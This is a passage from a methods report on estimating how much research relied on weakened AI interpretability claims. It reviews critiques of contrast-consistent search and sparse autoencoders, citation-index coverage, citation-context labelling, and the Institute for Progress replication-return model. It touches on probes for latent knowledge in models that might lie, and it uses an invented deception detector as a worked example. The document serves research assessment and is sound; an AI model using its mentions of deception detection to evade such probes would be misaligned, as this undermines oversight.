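Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out what a language model knows without relying on what it says and without giving it any correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it in December 2022. The method takes a yes-or-no question, writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then trains a probe that gives each version a probability p of being true, by minimising

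[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second requires one of them to be close to zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. They argued that CCS worked because truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. They also said they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie.

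A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the explanation fails. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, however irrelevant, with h equal to 1 or 0, a probe can output p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to one, so the first term is zero, and one of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by tracking any such property, so the formula does not favor truth.

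The proof does not show that training will find an irrelevant property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In another, a character called Alice gave her opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt.

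There were already signs of the problem in the original paper, where a standard statistical method that ignores the consistency conditions scored 70.1%, just 1.1 points below CCS. Scott Emmons pointed this out in May 2023.

Later work has mostly confirmed the challenge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepted that CCS may pick up some prominent feature other than knowledge, and tried to fix this. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 63% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with about 91% for a newer method that also works without being given correct answers. Other methods share the underlying problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested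 several methods on judging whether political statements were accurate, and nearly all gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

Supervised probes can fail in a similar way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can pass ordinary checks while it remains unclear whether it tracks the truth or the answer the model was instructed to give. The paper recommends testing probes on cases where the two differ.

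The proof invalidates the explanation, but the accuracy claim still holds in a narrower form. CCS answered questions well on the original prompts, and it fails mainly when something else in the text is more prominent than the truth.

### The completed table

| Claim | First public | Main challenge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs produce many features that people can read | September 2023 | None that defeats it | Standing |
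| High readability scores show that a feature reflects what the model learned | October 2023 | Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Narrowed to small models |
| SAEs find the model's true concepts | September 2023, as a hope | Paulo and Belrose, January 2025 | In doubt |
| SAEs beat simpler methods at detecting a known concept | May 2024, assumed | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025; Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | Void |
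| SAEs beat simpler methods at steering | May 2024, assumed | Negative and positive results since 2025 | In doubt |
| SAEs help people find concepts they had not specified | February 2025, first direct comparison | Simple methods sometimes do as well | Standing |
| CCS answers more accurately than asking the model | December 2022 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | Narrowed to prompts without a stronger distraction |
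| CCS finds knowledge because knowledge is consistent | December 2022 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | Void |

### When the exposure window closes

Experts rarely change their minds on the same day, so a single closing date suggests more precision than the evidence allows. A workable rule uses three dates for each claim:

1. The early date is when someone first published a direct test that went against the claim. An argument without a test does not count, so Potts's doubts of August 2024 close nothing.
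2. The central date is when people who had invested their own work in the claim reported that it had failed, or when someone published a proof against it, whichever came first.
3. The late date is when people who still recommend or try to improve the method accepted the criticism in print.

For SAEs and known concepts, these dates are February 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues released their preprint; March 2025, when the DeepMind team posted its results; and June 2025, when Peng and colleagues released the first version of their defence. The window opened in May 2024 and lasted 9 to 13 months, with 10 as the central figure.

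The range is much wider for the CCS explanation. Fabien Roger showed in March 2023 that several different probes could satisfy the formula, the proof came in December 2023, and the attempted repair followed in July 2024. The window could be 3, 12 or 19 months, depending on which of these events ends it, so reporting only the middle figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

The closing date applies to a project's start date, where that is known, because work on a paper published in summer 2025 may have begun the previous autumn. Projects that began after the late date belong in a separate list, because their authors could have known about the problem. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) probably belongs there. It appeared 16 months after the attempted repair and still presents CCS as a way to extract a model's factual beliefs. If a claim is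 still in doubt and has no late date, the high estimate covers work up to the day the estimator stops counting.

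## Tracing follow-up work and reading what each citation does

After grading each claim and dating its exposure window, the estimator searches for later work that may have relied on it, collecting everything that cites, links to or names the original publication. Someone then reads how each item uses the publication, and most items drop out at this stage. Searching too widely therefore does little harm, but the estimate will permanently omit any work the search misses.

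### Citation indexes

A citation index is a database of publications and the references between them. In a forward citation search, the estimator starts from the original paper and looks up everything that cites it. The indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar offer this search for free. They gather their data differently, so both are worth searching.

OpenAlex relies heavily on records that publishers and repositories supply. It held 271.3 million works in November 2025, but 64% of the records had no references (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). Some of those works, such as library guides, may have had few to begin with. OpenAlex also drops a reference when it has no record of the cited work, which is a more serious problem. The commercial indexes Web of Science and Scopus keep such references. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert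 and colleagues, 2024) examined 16.8 million papers that all three databases contain. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, about 19% fewer than the 725 million and 727 million in the other two. The three had comparable numbers when the study counted only references to works inside each database, so most of the missing references probably point to works outside OpenAlex.

Coverage of preprints, which matter most for AI safety, looks better. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) matched only 66.8% of an older set of arXiv preprints to OpenAlex records. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 98% of about 3.1 million preprints from several servers. The two studies used different matching methods, so OpenAlex itself may not have improved that much. A preprint's OpenAlex record can also lack a complete list of references.

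Citation counts vary widely when an index splits a work into several records. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the design behind today's language models, has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Google Scholar tends to combine the versions of a paper, while OpenAlex keeps them apart. The estimator should therefore look up every version of the original paper and merge the lists of citing works. When two databases disagree, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) takes the larger count for each paper. This gives a better minimum, but merging the lists of citing works is better still because each database may contain works the other lacks.

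Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, draws on more than 50 sources, including its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) explains that the service reads the reference list from a paper's PDF, so it can find references that the publisher never supplied. It also links each citation to the sentence that contains it, which saves time when checking how a paper uses the work it cites.

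Semantic Scholar's coverage of recent conference papers is weak. *MasterSet* (2026) compared its records with the official proceedings of four AI conferences and found missing and spurious entries in every year tested. The gaps were largest for 2024 and 2025, the years when the exposure window for SAEs was open, because Semantic Scholar had not yet added many papers. The comparison searched by conference, so some of the missing papers may still be in the index as preprints. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found that many computer science venue names were also missing or confused in OpenAlex. An estimator should therefore not filter by venue in either index.

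The merged list will contain duplicates, mostly preprints and their conference versions. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* treats two records as the same paper if they have the same year, the same author surnames in the same order, and titles that differ by no more than 25%. The year condition does not suit preprints, because the conference version often appears a year later. The title condition can also fail, as when Peng and colleagues cut six words that made up more than a quarter of their title's length. A person should therefore check any two records with the same authors.

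Citation indexes can lead to different conclusions even when their counts broadly agree. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) examined whether papers that replicate receive more citations. Using a simple model, Raff found no clear relationship with Google Scholar's counts and a strong one with Semantic Scholar's, although the yearly counts were highly correlated. Raff attributes the discrepancy more to the model, which pooled several fields, than to the data. Still, an estimator can easily calculate the total from each index separately and report any large difference.

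### Forum posts, web pages and code

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* as a web page. Such a page may have no PDF or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for a document). If OpenAlex has no record of the page, its citation data will omit every reference to that page. Google Scholar covers a wider range of web documents, with less quality control. The estimator can also search the full text of papers for the page's title and address, or find the papers that cite a preprint people tend to cite alongside it, such as the 2023 preprint by Cunningham and colleagues for SAEs.

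Follow-up work in forum posts is also hard to find because posts have no formal reference lists, and authors usually link to earlier work in the text. Many LessWrong posts display a list of other posts that link to them, which the estimator can use as a rough forward search. This misses posts that name a method without linking to it, so the estimator should also search for the name. Project lists from fellowship programmes can help find some of the work that these searches miss.

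For software, the estimator searches code on GitHub and models on Hugging Face for the names of the method, its package and any trained models released with it. A repository that needs the package to run is stronger evidence of use than one that mentions it in a description. But many repositories are copies or coursework, and others hold the code for a paper already on the list. Each row of the final list should therefore cover one project and include its paper, posts and code.

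### Reading the sentences around a citation

Citation context analysis means reading the text around a citation to work out what the citation is for. The estimator extracts the citing sentence, a sentence or two on either side, and the section heading, then assigns a label. The examples below return to the invented method for detecting deception and credit it to Lee and colleagues, who are also invented.

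| Label | Example sentence | Did the work rely on the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "Several teams have looked for signs of deception inside language models, including Lee et al." | No |
| Comparison | "Our detector catches 91% of false answers, and Lee et al.'s catches 88%." | Usually not |
| Use of a method | "We removed deceptive answers from our data with Lee et al.'s detector." | Yes, if the results need the detector to work |
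| Extension | "We adapt Lee et al.'s detector to long conversations." | Yes |
| Motivation | "Lee et al. showed that deception is visible in activations, so we ask when it appears during training." | Yes |
| Criticism | "On our data, Lee et al.'s detector does no better than counting words." | No, but list it separately |

A paper may cite an earlier work as background in its introduction and also use that work's method in its experiments. The estimator then uses the label that shows the most reliance to decide whether the paper stays on the list. The estimator also has to record which claim the paper used. A project that used SAEs to suggest hypotheses is labeled "use of a method", but it relied on a claim that still stands. A project that borrows only a dataset from a weakened paper may not have relied on any of that paper's findings.

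A citation that motivates a paper is easy to miss because it often appears in the introduction, where most citations are background. One test is whether the researchers would still have had a reason to ask their question without the cited claim. If not, the paper relied on that claim.

People agree more often on whether a citation matters than on its exact function. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) labelled 465 citations between computational linguistics papers as related work, comparison, use or extension. Two experts labelled a subset of these and agreed on 83.6% of them. Agreement rose to 93.9% when the team merged the first two labels into "incidental" and the last two into "important". An estimator with little time could therefore have a second reader check only the final yes-or-no decision.

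### What automatic labels can do

Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a classifier on their 465 citations. It relied mainly on how often a paper cited the earlier work and in which sections. When they set it to find 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations it selected were important. Suppose 800 papers cite a result and 120 of them depend on it. A classifier with the same rates would select about 166 papers, including 108 that depend on the result and 58 that don't, and would miss the other 12 dependent papers.

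The last few important citations are the hardest to find. *Incidental or influential?* (2017) tested a similar classifier on the same data. The classifier found many of the influential citations with few mistakes, but its precision fell substantially as the researchers tried to find the rest.

Semantic Scholar's "Highly Influential" flag draws on the 2015 study but uses a simpler rule. According to Kinney and colleagues, a citation qualifies if the citing paper mentions the work at least three times without citing anything else in the same sentence, uses a phrase such as "build upon", or refers to a table or figure in the citing sentence. The 2015 accuracy figures are for that study's classifier and may not hold for this rule.

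The rule is also a poor measure of dependence for two reasons. First, it excludes citations between papers that share an author, although Valenzuela and colleagues had treated a shared author as a sign of importance. Teams often extend their own results, and the rule would miss all of that work. Second, it counts a reference to a table as a sign of influence because such a reference suggests a direct comparison, but the 2015 study had classed comparisons as incidental. A paper that finds a method worse than a simple baseline could easily qualify. Semantic Scholar separately labels citations as background, use of methods or comparison of results, but it has no label for criticism.

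Another service, scite, sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. These categories record agreement more than reliance. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions on them, and its "supporting" label covers both a finding that agrees with the citing paper and a method that the paper uses. In that study, a language model labelled citing sentences, and comparing its labels with the majority view of three people gave a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People's citations in the study's data were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. If the compared sentences had the same mix, a kappa of 0.60 would mean the model and the people agreed on about 78% of them.

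General-purpose language models can work with any set of labels, including those in the table above. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) tested open models by prompting them with a few labelled examples and by training them further on a small labelled set. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) also began with prompting, using 2,650 labelled sentences from computer science articles and five labels. An estimator can prompt a model with the coding guide and some real examples.

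A citation classifier can have high accuracy and still miss important citations, because most citations are incidental. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports an accuracy of 92.5% for one older classifier. On the data that Valenzuela and colleagues collected, a program that labelled every citation incidental would have been 85.4% accurate without finding any important ones. The share of dependent papers that a classifier finds is more informative than its accuracy.

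Labelling may also become harder as more authors write with language models. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from 1,746 conference papers published in 2025 and asked six models to write replacements. Between 11 and 17% of the replacements were contrasting, compared with 19% of the originals. Where a person had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one 12.5 to 31% of the time. The models also cited more popular papers than the original authors did, which could give a famous result extra citations from people who never used it. The effect in published papers is probably smaller, because the models had only the surrounding text and authors can correct a draft.

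### Checking the labels by hand

Whatever classifier the estimator uses, someone should read a random sample. Suppose 800 papers cite the invented deception detector. The estimator reads 100 of them, picked at random, and finds that 15 depend on it. The best estimate is 15% of 800, or 120 papers. A common formula for the 95% interval around a share p in a sample of n is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

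with z = 1.96. Here p is 0.15 and n is 100, and the interval runs from 9.3% to 23.3%, which is 74 to 186 papers. The high figure is two and a half times the low one, before anyone has estimated how long a paper takes to write. Since the sample covers an eighth of the list, a standard correction narrows the range slightly, to between 77 and 181. If the estimator read 400 papers and found the same share, the corrected range would be about 102 to 141.

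The same 100 papers give only a rough estimate of how many dependent papers a classifier misses, because only 15 of them are dependent. If the classifier found 13 of the 15, its true detection rate for dependent papers could be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

Sampling the papers the classifier selected separately from those it rejected is more efficient. Suppose it selected 166 of the 800. The estimator reads 50 of these and finds 32 dependent, then reads 50 of the 634 rejected papers and finds one. Scaling up gives about 106 dependent papers among those selected and 13 among those rejected, or 119 in total. But finding one dependent paper in 50 is compatible with anything from 2 to 67 among the 634 rejected papers. The range for the selected papers is narrower, at 83 to 126, so any further reading should start with the rejected papers.

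These intervals cover only sampling error. If the reader wrongly marks 5 of the 85 independent papers in the first sample as dependent, the count rises from 15 to 20 and the estimate from 120 to 160. A second reader is needed to catch such mistakes.

### How citations turned a weak claim into accepted fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced one medical claim through all the papers that discussed it. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis and damages them. Greenberg found 242 papers with statements about the claim and 675 citations linking them. He labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

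Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, had original data supporting the claim, and six papers had data that weakened it. The four received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six received about two each. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Some authors cited a paper with mostly negative results as confirmation of the claim.

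The claim spread mainly through papers that had no new data. Greenberg counted every chain of citations leading from one paper to another and found that 95% passed through four review articles, all by the same research group. Some statements became more certain as later papers cited them. One paper proposed that β amyloid "may" represent an early change in the disease, and later papers cited this as fact. Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim and did not test whether it was true.

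Greenberg's network included 17 papers on experiments in animals or cells that were supposed to model the disease, which is the kind of work an exposure estimate should capture. Of their 32 citations to the original data, 31 went to the four supportive papers. Greenberg also requested 27 grant proposals from the National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of the nine contained biased or unfounded citations, some of which helped justify the request for money. Grant proposals can therefore show that a project relied on a claim even when the resulting paper barely mentions it.

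This is probably an extreme case, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network around a lung operation, in which a paper questioning the surgery was cited only twice. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found a much milder bias in research on the chemical bisphenol A, where papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers with negative results.

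An estimator can check for the same bias by searching for papers that cite the main critique as well as those that cite the original result. When a dependent paper cites both, its authors knew of the problem. If most papers published after the critique cite only the original, the exposure window probably stayed open longer than its central date suggests.

### Citations after a retraction

Researchers keep citing papers even after journals retract them. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer examined 12.2 million articles published from 2005 to 2024. Articles from 2005 contained 688 references to papers that journals had already retracted, and articles from 2024 contained 15,339. By their counts, the share of articles with at least one such reference rose from 0.18% to 1.4%. (Their summary gives 1.69%, which does not match the counts.) Some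 of this growth reflects the rise in retractions, and some researchers probably finished writing before journals retracted the papers they cited.

The reason for a late citation matters too. *Post retraction citations in context* looked at 33 recent citations of a 2010 paper that its authors had retracted in 2014, and found them mostly positive. The authors had said in the retraction notice that the errors did not affect their conclusions, so later readers may have thought they could still rely on them. Most weakened AI safety results have no notice, so they are likely to get late citations as well. A rising citation count is therefore weak evidence that a result has survived criticism.

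### Common errors

A project can depend on a weakened result without citing it. If a team uses Lee and colleagues' detector to label a dataset, for example, a fellow who later trains a model on those labels may cite only the dataset. To find such second-generation work, the estimator runs another forward search only from papers already judged dependent, then reads the papers it finds with the same coding guide.

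Counting everything connected to a weakened paper would greatly overstate the work built on it. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed citations of retracted papers through six steps and defined harm as a shortfall in citations compared with similar papers. In the fourth year after publication, the median shortfall was 19% for papers that cited a retracted paper directly and 47% for papers six steps away. An effect caused by the retracted papers would be expected to fade with distance, so the measure probably reflects something else. A paper can also attract few citations without having relied on anything false. Links through authors are even weaker evidence. *Quantifying structural vulnerabilities and resilience to research integrity risks* (2026) found that 22% of the literature in ten biomedical fields cites an author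 with a retraction, yet most topics cite retracted work no more than the baseline rate.

Longer searches also return the same work repeatedly, and Huang and colleagues found that the share of duplicates grew with each step. Greenberg's 242 papers produced 220,553 supportive chains of citations, so an estimate that added up chains instead of projects could be far too high. Different papers can also report the same work. Greenberg thought two of the four supportive papers probably contained mostly the same data, although neither cited the other.

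Valenzuela and colleagues noticed that some authors name a method, such as "Stanford parser", without citing its source each time. They tried to extract such names automatically, but only 46 of 119 were complete and unambiguous. Searches for "sparse autoencoder" have a similar problem because the term is older than the 2023 papers. No search will find a project that people abandoned without writing anything. The estimator can ask research groups and fellowship programmes about such projects, and should keep any allowance for them on a separate line.

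Finally, a classifier may count critics among the people whom a result misled. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs throughout their critique, so by most automatic measures they look like heavy users. Software is better at finding such papers than at telling what they concluded. In *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies*, de Ruiter (2023) trained a program to tell replication studies from the studies they repeated. It reached an AUROC of 0.886 (0.5 is chance), but only 0.664 at telling failed replications from successful ones. A person should therefore read every paper that tests the claim.

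The cost of these tests belongs on a separate line, as the cost of correcting the result. An estimator who wants to include all the work the claim prompted, as with the chemotherapy trials, can add it back. Work that began as an attempt to use the claim stays in gross exposure even if it ended with a negative finding, because its researchers relied on the claim when they chose the project. One team's work can fall into both categories. Much of the earlier SAE work by Nanda's team may have been dependent, while its comparison with linear probes was a test.

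## Turning citations into paper-equivalents

Most papers that cite a result would have been much the same without it. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which authors said that 54% of their references had little or no influence on their research choices. Counting every citation as one wasted paper would therefore overstate gross exposure many times over. To convert citations into paper-equivalents, the estimator needs to know what share of the citing papers the result influenced and how much of each of those papers depended on it.

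The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made both estimates for biomedicine in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had suggested spending at least 20% of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget on replication, and IFP wanted to know when money is better spent on a replication than on new research. It used a model to estimate how much follow-up work a failed replication would prevent and what that work would have cost.

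### What goes into the model

The formula is

return = (chance of overturning the study × papers' worth of follow-up averted × cost per paper) ÷ cost of the replication

A return of 1 means that the replication is worth as much as new research at the same price. These are the inputs for a typical biomedical paper:

| Input | Value | Where IFP got it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is unreliable | 11% | 110 replication reports |
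| Citations over 15 years | 50 | Median paper in medicine or biology |
| When citations arrive | 2.5% in year one, 7.5% in year two, about 12% in each of years three to five | Average citation history |
| Fall in citations after a failed replication | About 10% in the first year, about 35% after a few years | Two sets of replication studies |
| Citations reflecting a "major influence" | 7.5% | Survey of authors |
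| Citations reflecting a "very major influence" | 2% | Survey of authors |
| Share of a paper that each kind of influence changes | 25% for major, 85% for very major | Assumption |
| Cost per paper | $300,000 | A $2.4 million grant producing about eight papers |
| Cost per replication | $75,000 | Average of $52,574 in a cancer biology project, raised to cover donated supplies and administration |

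The 11% is much lower than the failure rates of around 50% that large replication projects report. IFP argues that many replications fail for harmless reasons, such as chance or a lack of experimental skill, so it instead used reports from the Institute for Replication. These fully overturned the conclusions of 3.5% of papers and substantially weakened those of another 16.5%. IFP counted all of the first group and half of the second, which gives 11.75%, closer to 12% than 11%. The reports mostly reanalysed existing data, and IFP accepts that repeating the experiments might reveal more problems.

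### Rebuilding the return of 0.16

IFP reports a return of 0.16 for a typical paper that came out three years before the replication. By then the paper has received 22% of its 50 citations, or 11, which leaves 39 that a failed replication could still affect.

IFP's essay gives the size of the fall in citations at the start and end, but not in between. The table below assumes that the fall grows evenly from 10% to 35% over three years, and that 10% of all citations arrive in year six.

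| Year after publication | Citations expected | Fall | Citations averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 6 | 18% | 1.08 |
| 6 | 5 | 27% | 1.35 |
| 7 to 15 | 22 | 35% | 7.70 |
| Total | 39 | | 10.73 |

The remaining steps are:

1. An average citation represents 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.03575 of a paper.
2. The 10.73 averted citations therefore represent 0.38 of a paper, which at $300,000 per paper is about $115,000.
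3. The replication has an 11% chance of overturning the study, so the expected saving is about $12,700.
4. Dividing by the $75,000 cost of the replication gives 0.17.

This is slightly above the published 0.16. The same assumptions also give results about 9% too high for each of IFP's two other cases, so citations probably fall a little more slowly in IFP's own model. The result is more sensitive to the speed of the fall than to the rounding of the 11%. If citations fell by 35% immediately, the return would be 0.21, while using 11.75% for the chance of unreliability would give 0.18.

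The model counts the full cost of the averted work as a saving, without subtracting any retained value, so its savings are gross figures.

### Why some replications return far more

IFP's second case is a paper that will receive 200 citations and has a 20% chance of being unreliable, which gives a return of 1.36. The third is a paper with 600 citations and a one-in-three chance of being unreliable, which gives a return of 7.77. IFP uses the same replication timing and cost in all three cases.

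Most of the difference comes from the citations. The third paper has 12 times as many as the first and is three times as likely to be unreliable. Its citations are also about 1.4 times as influential on average, because IFP assumes the influential share rises with a paper's fame. Multiplying the three factors gives about 50, roughly the ratio of 7.77 to 0.16. The third case also assumes someone can tell in advance which famous papers are doubtful.

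The return also depends on timing. Replicating the 200-citation paper after six years instead of three cuts the return from 1.36 to 0.71. Replicating the 600-citation paper after two years, at 20% of the original's cost instead of 25%, raises the return from 7.77 to more than 11. IFP estimates that about 7% of NIH-funded papers would give a return above 1.5. Replicating that 7% would cost about 1.4% of the NIH budget, far less than the 20% Kennedy suggested.

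### The survey behind the influence rates

The influence rates almost certainly come from the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, since IFP quotes its answer choices. In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 authors of papers from 2015 and asked each about two works their paper had cited. The team received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references.

Authors rated each reference on a five-point scale, which the team described in an earlier preprint, *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020). At the lowest level, the paper would have been very similar without the reference. A "major" influence affected a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method, and a "very major" influence motivated the entire project. The preprint also reports that authors discovered about 58% of their references before the project or in its early stages. The others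 came too late to have motivated the project.

Overall, 17.6% of references had a major or very major influence. The team also fitted a curve for how this share changes with the number of citations a paper already has. On the curve, the share rises from 6.2% for a paper with one citation to 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. At 50 citations it is about 10.6%, close to IFP's combined 9.5%.

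These figures are well below the overall 17.6%, probably because the curve describes a typical author, with factors such as expertise held constant, while the 17.6% also reflects authors who rate many of their references as influential. Unusually famous references cannot explain the gap, because the median reference in the survey had only 21 citations, according to the supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. Anyone who wants the average over all citing papers has a good case for using 17.6%, which would nearly double the result.

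The survey has other limits. Only 15% of the authors contacted reached the last page. The 15 fields did not include computer science; the nearest were electrical engineering and telecommunications. The team first sampled cited works that were 5, 10 or 15 years old when the 2015 papers cited them, so the survey shows little about how researchers use a method in its first year. The answers are also self-reported, although authors did not report more influence when the survey displayed a high citation count.

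Another problem is that a result can influence a paper that doesn't rely on its claim. A paper written to refute a result would not exist without it, so its authors could truthfully report a very major influence, which IFP weights at 85%.

### The formula for paper-equivalents

An estimator who already knows that a result was weakened does not need the 11%. The cost of a replication and the fall in citations also drop out, because gross exposure counts the work that people did, whether or not a check could have prevented it. What remains is

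dependent paper-equivalents = citations × (very major share × 0.85 + major share × 0.25)

For a paper with 50 citations, this gives 50 × 0.03575, or about 1.8 paper-equivalents. If 17.6% of the citations were influential, in the same proportions, the answer would be 3.3.

For a paper with 600 citations, the estimator has to interpolate, because IFP gives rates only for 50 citations (7.5% and 2%) and 2,000 citations (12% and 3%). The survey's curve follows the logarithm of the citation count, so it makes sense to interpolate on that scale. On it, 600 lies 67% of the way from 50 to 2,000, since ln(600/50) ÷ ln(2,000/50) = 0.67. The major share is then 7.5% + 0.67 × 4.5%, or 10.5%, and the very major share is 2.7%. The formula gives

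600 × (0.027 × 0.85 + 0.105 × 0.25) ≈ 29 paper-equivalents

A straight line between the two published points would give 25. The survey's curve gives the chance that a paper's *next* citation is influential, but a paper with 600 citations collected most of its early ones before it was famous. Averaging along the curve to account for this lowers the total from 29 to about 26.

The weights matter more than the interpolation. IFP chose 25% and 85% by judgement, based on the wording of the survey's answers. If a major influence changed half of a paper instead of a quarter, the 600-citation paper would have about 45 paper-equivalents.

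### How citations change after bad news

The fall in citations still matters when estimating how much an earlier check would have saved. Under IFP's assumptions, a failed replication after three years prevents about a fifth of a paper's lifetime citations, or roughly 6 of the 29 paper-equivalents.

The evidence for this fall is mixed. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. Predicted citations after the failure averaged 20.8 a year, 14% below the 24.1 expected if the papers had continued on their earlier course. The study's main model implies that the fall grew from about 14% in the year of the failed replication to about a third three years later, which is close to IFP's figures. But the study had no comparison group of papers without failed replications, so other criticism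 of the same papers may have caused part of the fall.

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, a smaller study with a comparison group, found a smaller effect. It examined 98 articles from 2008 that one project had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations by 5 to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication, so many of the citing authors may not have known about it. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Wallrich, Röseler and a colleague, 2026) is a larger analysis that draws on a library of more than 1,000 replications, but its results were still preliminary in May.

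Retractions reduce citations much more. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) compared about 1,000 retracted biomedical papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals and found that retraction cut citations by 69%. The cut was 73% for papers with invalid results, 66% for those with doubtful results, and 38% for those whose findings were still sound, although these differences were not statistically significant. An earlier study, *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012), also found an immediate and lasting decline. According to Matt Clancy's summary in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, the team examined later citations of 20 retracted papers and found that most of the citing authors either seemed to know of the retraction or were not building on the findings. Reliance may therefore fall faster than citations.

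Azoulay and colleagues also found that other people's papers on topics close to a retracted paper lost about 6% of their citations, and those in fast-growing fields lost 14%. IFP's model leaves this out. It is hard to say whether the omission makes replications look better or worse, because researchers who abandon a whole topic may give up sound work as well as unsound work.

AI safety critiques rarely lead to retraction, so their effect is probably closer to that of failed replications. The DeepMind team's post on SAEs may be an exception, because the critics had worked on the method themselves.

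### Applying the formula to AI safety

Three differences between the fields affect the result.

An AI safety paper may cost far less than $300,000. That would not change the number of paper-equivalents, or the return on a check if checks were cheaper in the same proportion. But checks may cost a smaller share of a paper than IFP assumes. IFP puts that share at 25%, while the estimate in zroe1's thread was 2 to 5% of a three-month project. If a typical paper took as much work as such a project, the return would rise from 0.16 to between 0.8 and 2. A check that short will miss some problems, though. It could show that a published result depends on a coding error, but it probably could not have replaced DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with linear probes.

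**Speed.** In IFP's biomedical profile, only 10% of citations arrive in the first two years. AI papers probably collect theirs sooner, because authors release preprints and start follow-up projects within weeks. Suppose a paper will eventually receive 600 citations and its exposure window lasts two years. The biomedical profile puts 60 citations in that window, or about 3 paper-equivalents. If half arrived in that time instead, there would be 300, or about 15 paper-equivalents. Citing papers have dates, so the estimator can count the citations in the window directly.

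Late checks are also less useful when citations arrive quickly. If 80% of citations arrived within three years, a failed replication at that point could affect only the remaining 20%. Even an immediate 35% drop in those would avert only 7% of the total.

**Directness.** Building a detector for harmful requests out of SAE features is a choice of method, which the survey's wording would class as a major influence. IFP weights major influences at 25%. But if the features turn out to be worse than a simple probe, most of the detector paper's main result may lose its value. If major influences were also weighted at 85%, the 50-citation paper would have 4 paper-equivalents instead of 1.8.

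### What a direct reading replaces

Reading the citing papers avoids most of these problems. In the invented example from the previous section, 800 papers cited a deception detector, and 15 of a random sample of 100 depended on it. Suppose 6 of the 15 relied on the detector completely, 5 relied on it for half their work, and 4 relied on it for a quarter. Their shares add up to 6 + 2.5 + 1 = 9.5 paper-equivalents in the sample, or 76 across all 800 papers. The formula, with the same logarithmic interpolation, gives about 40.

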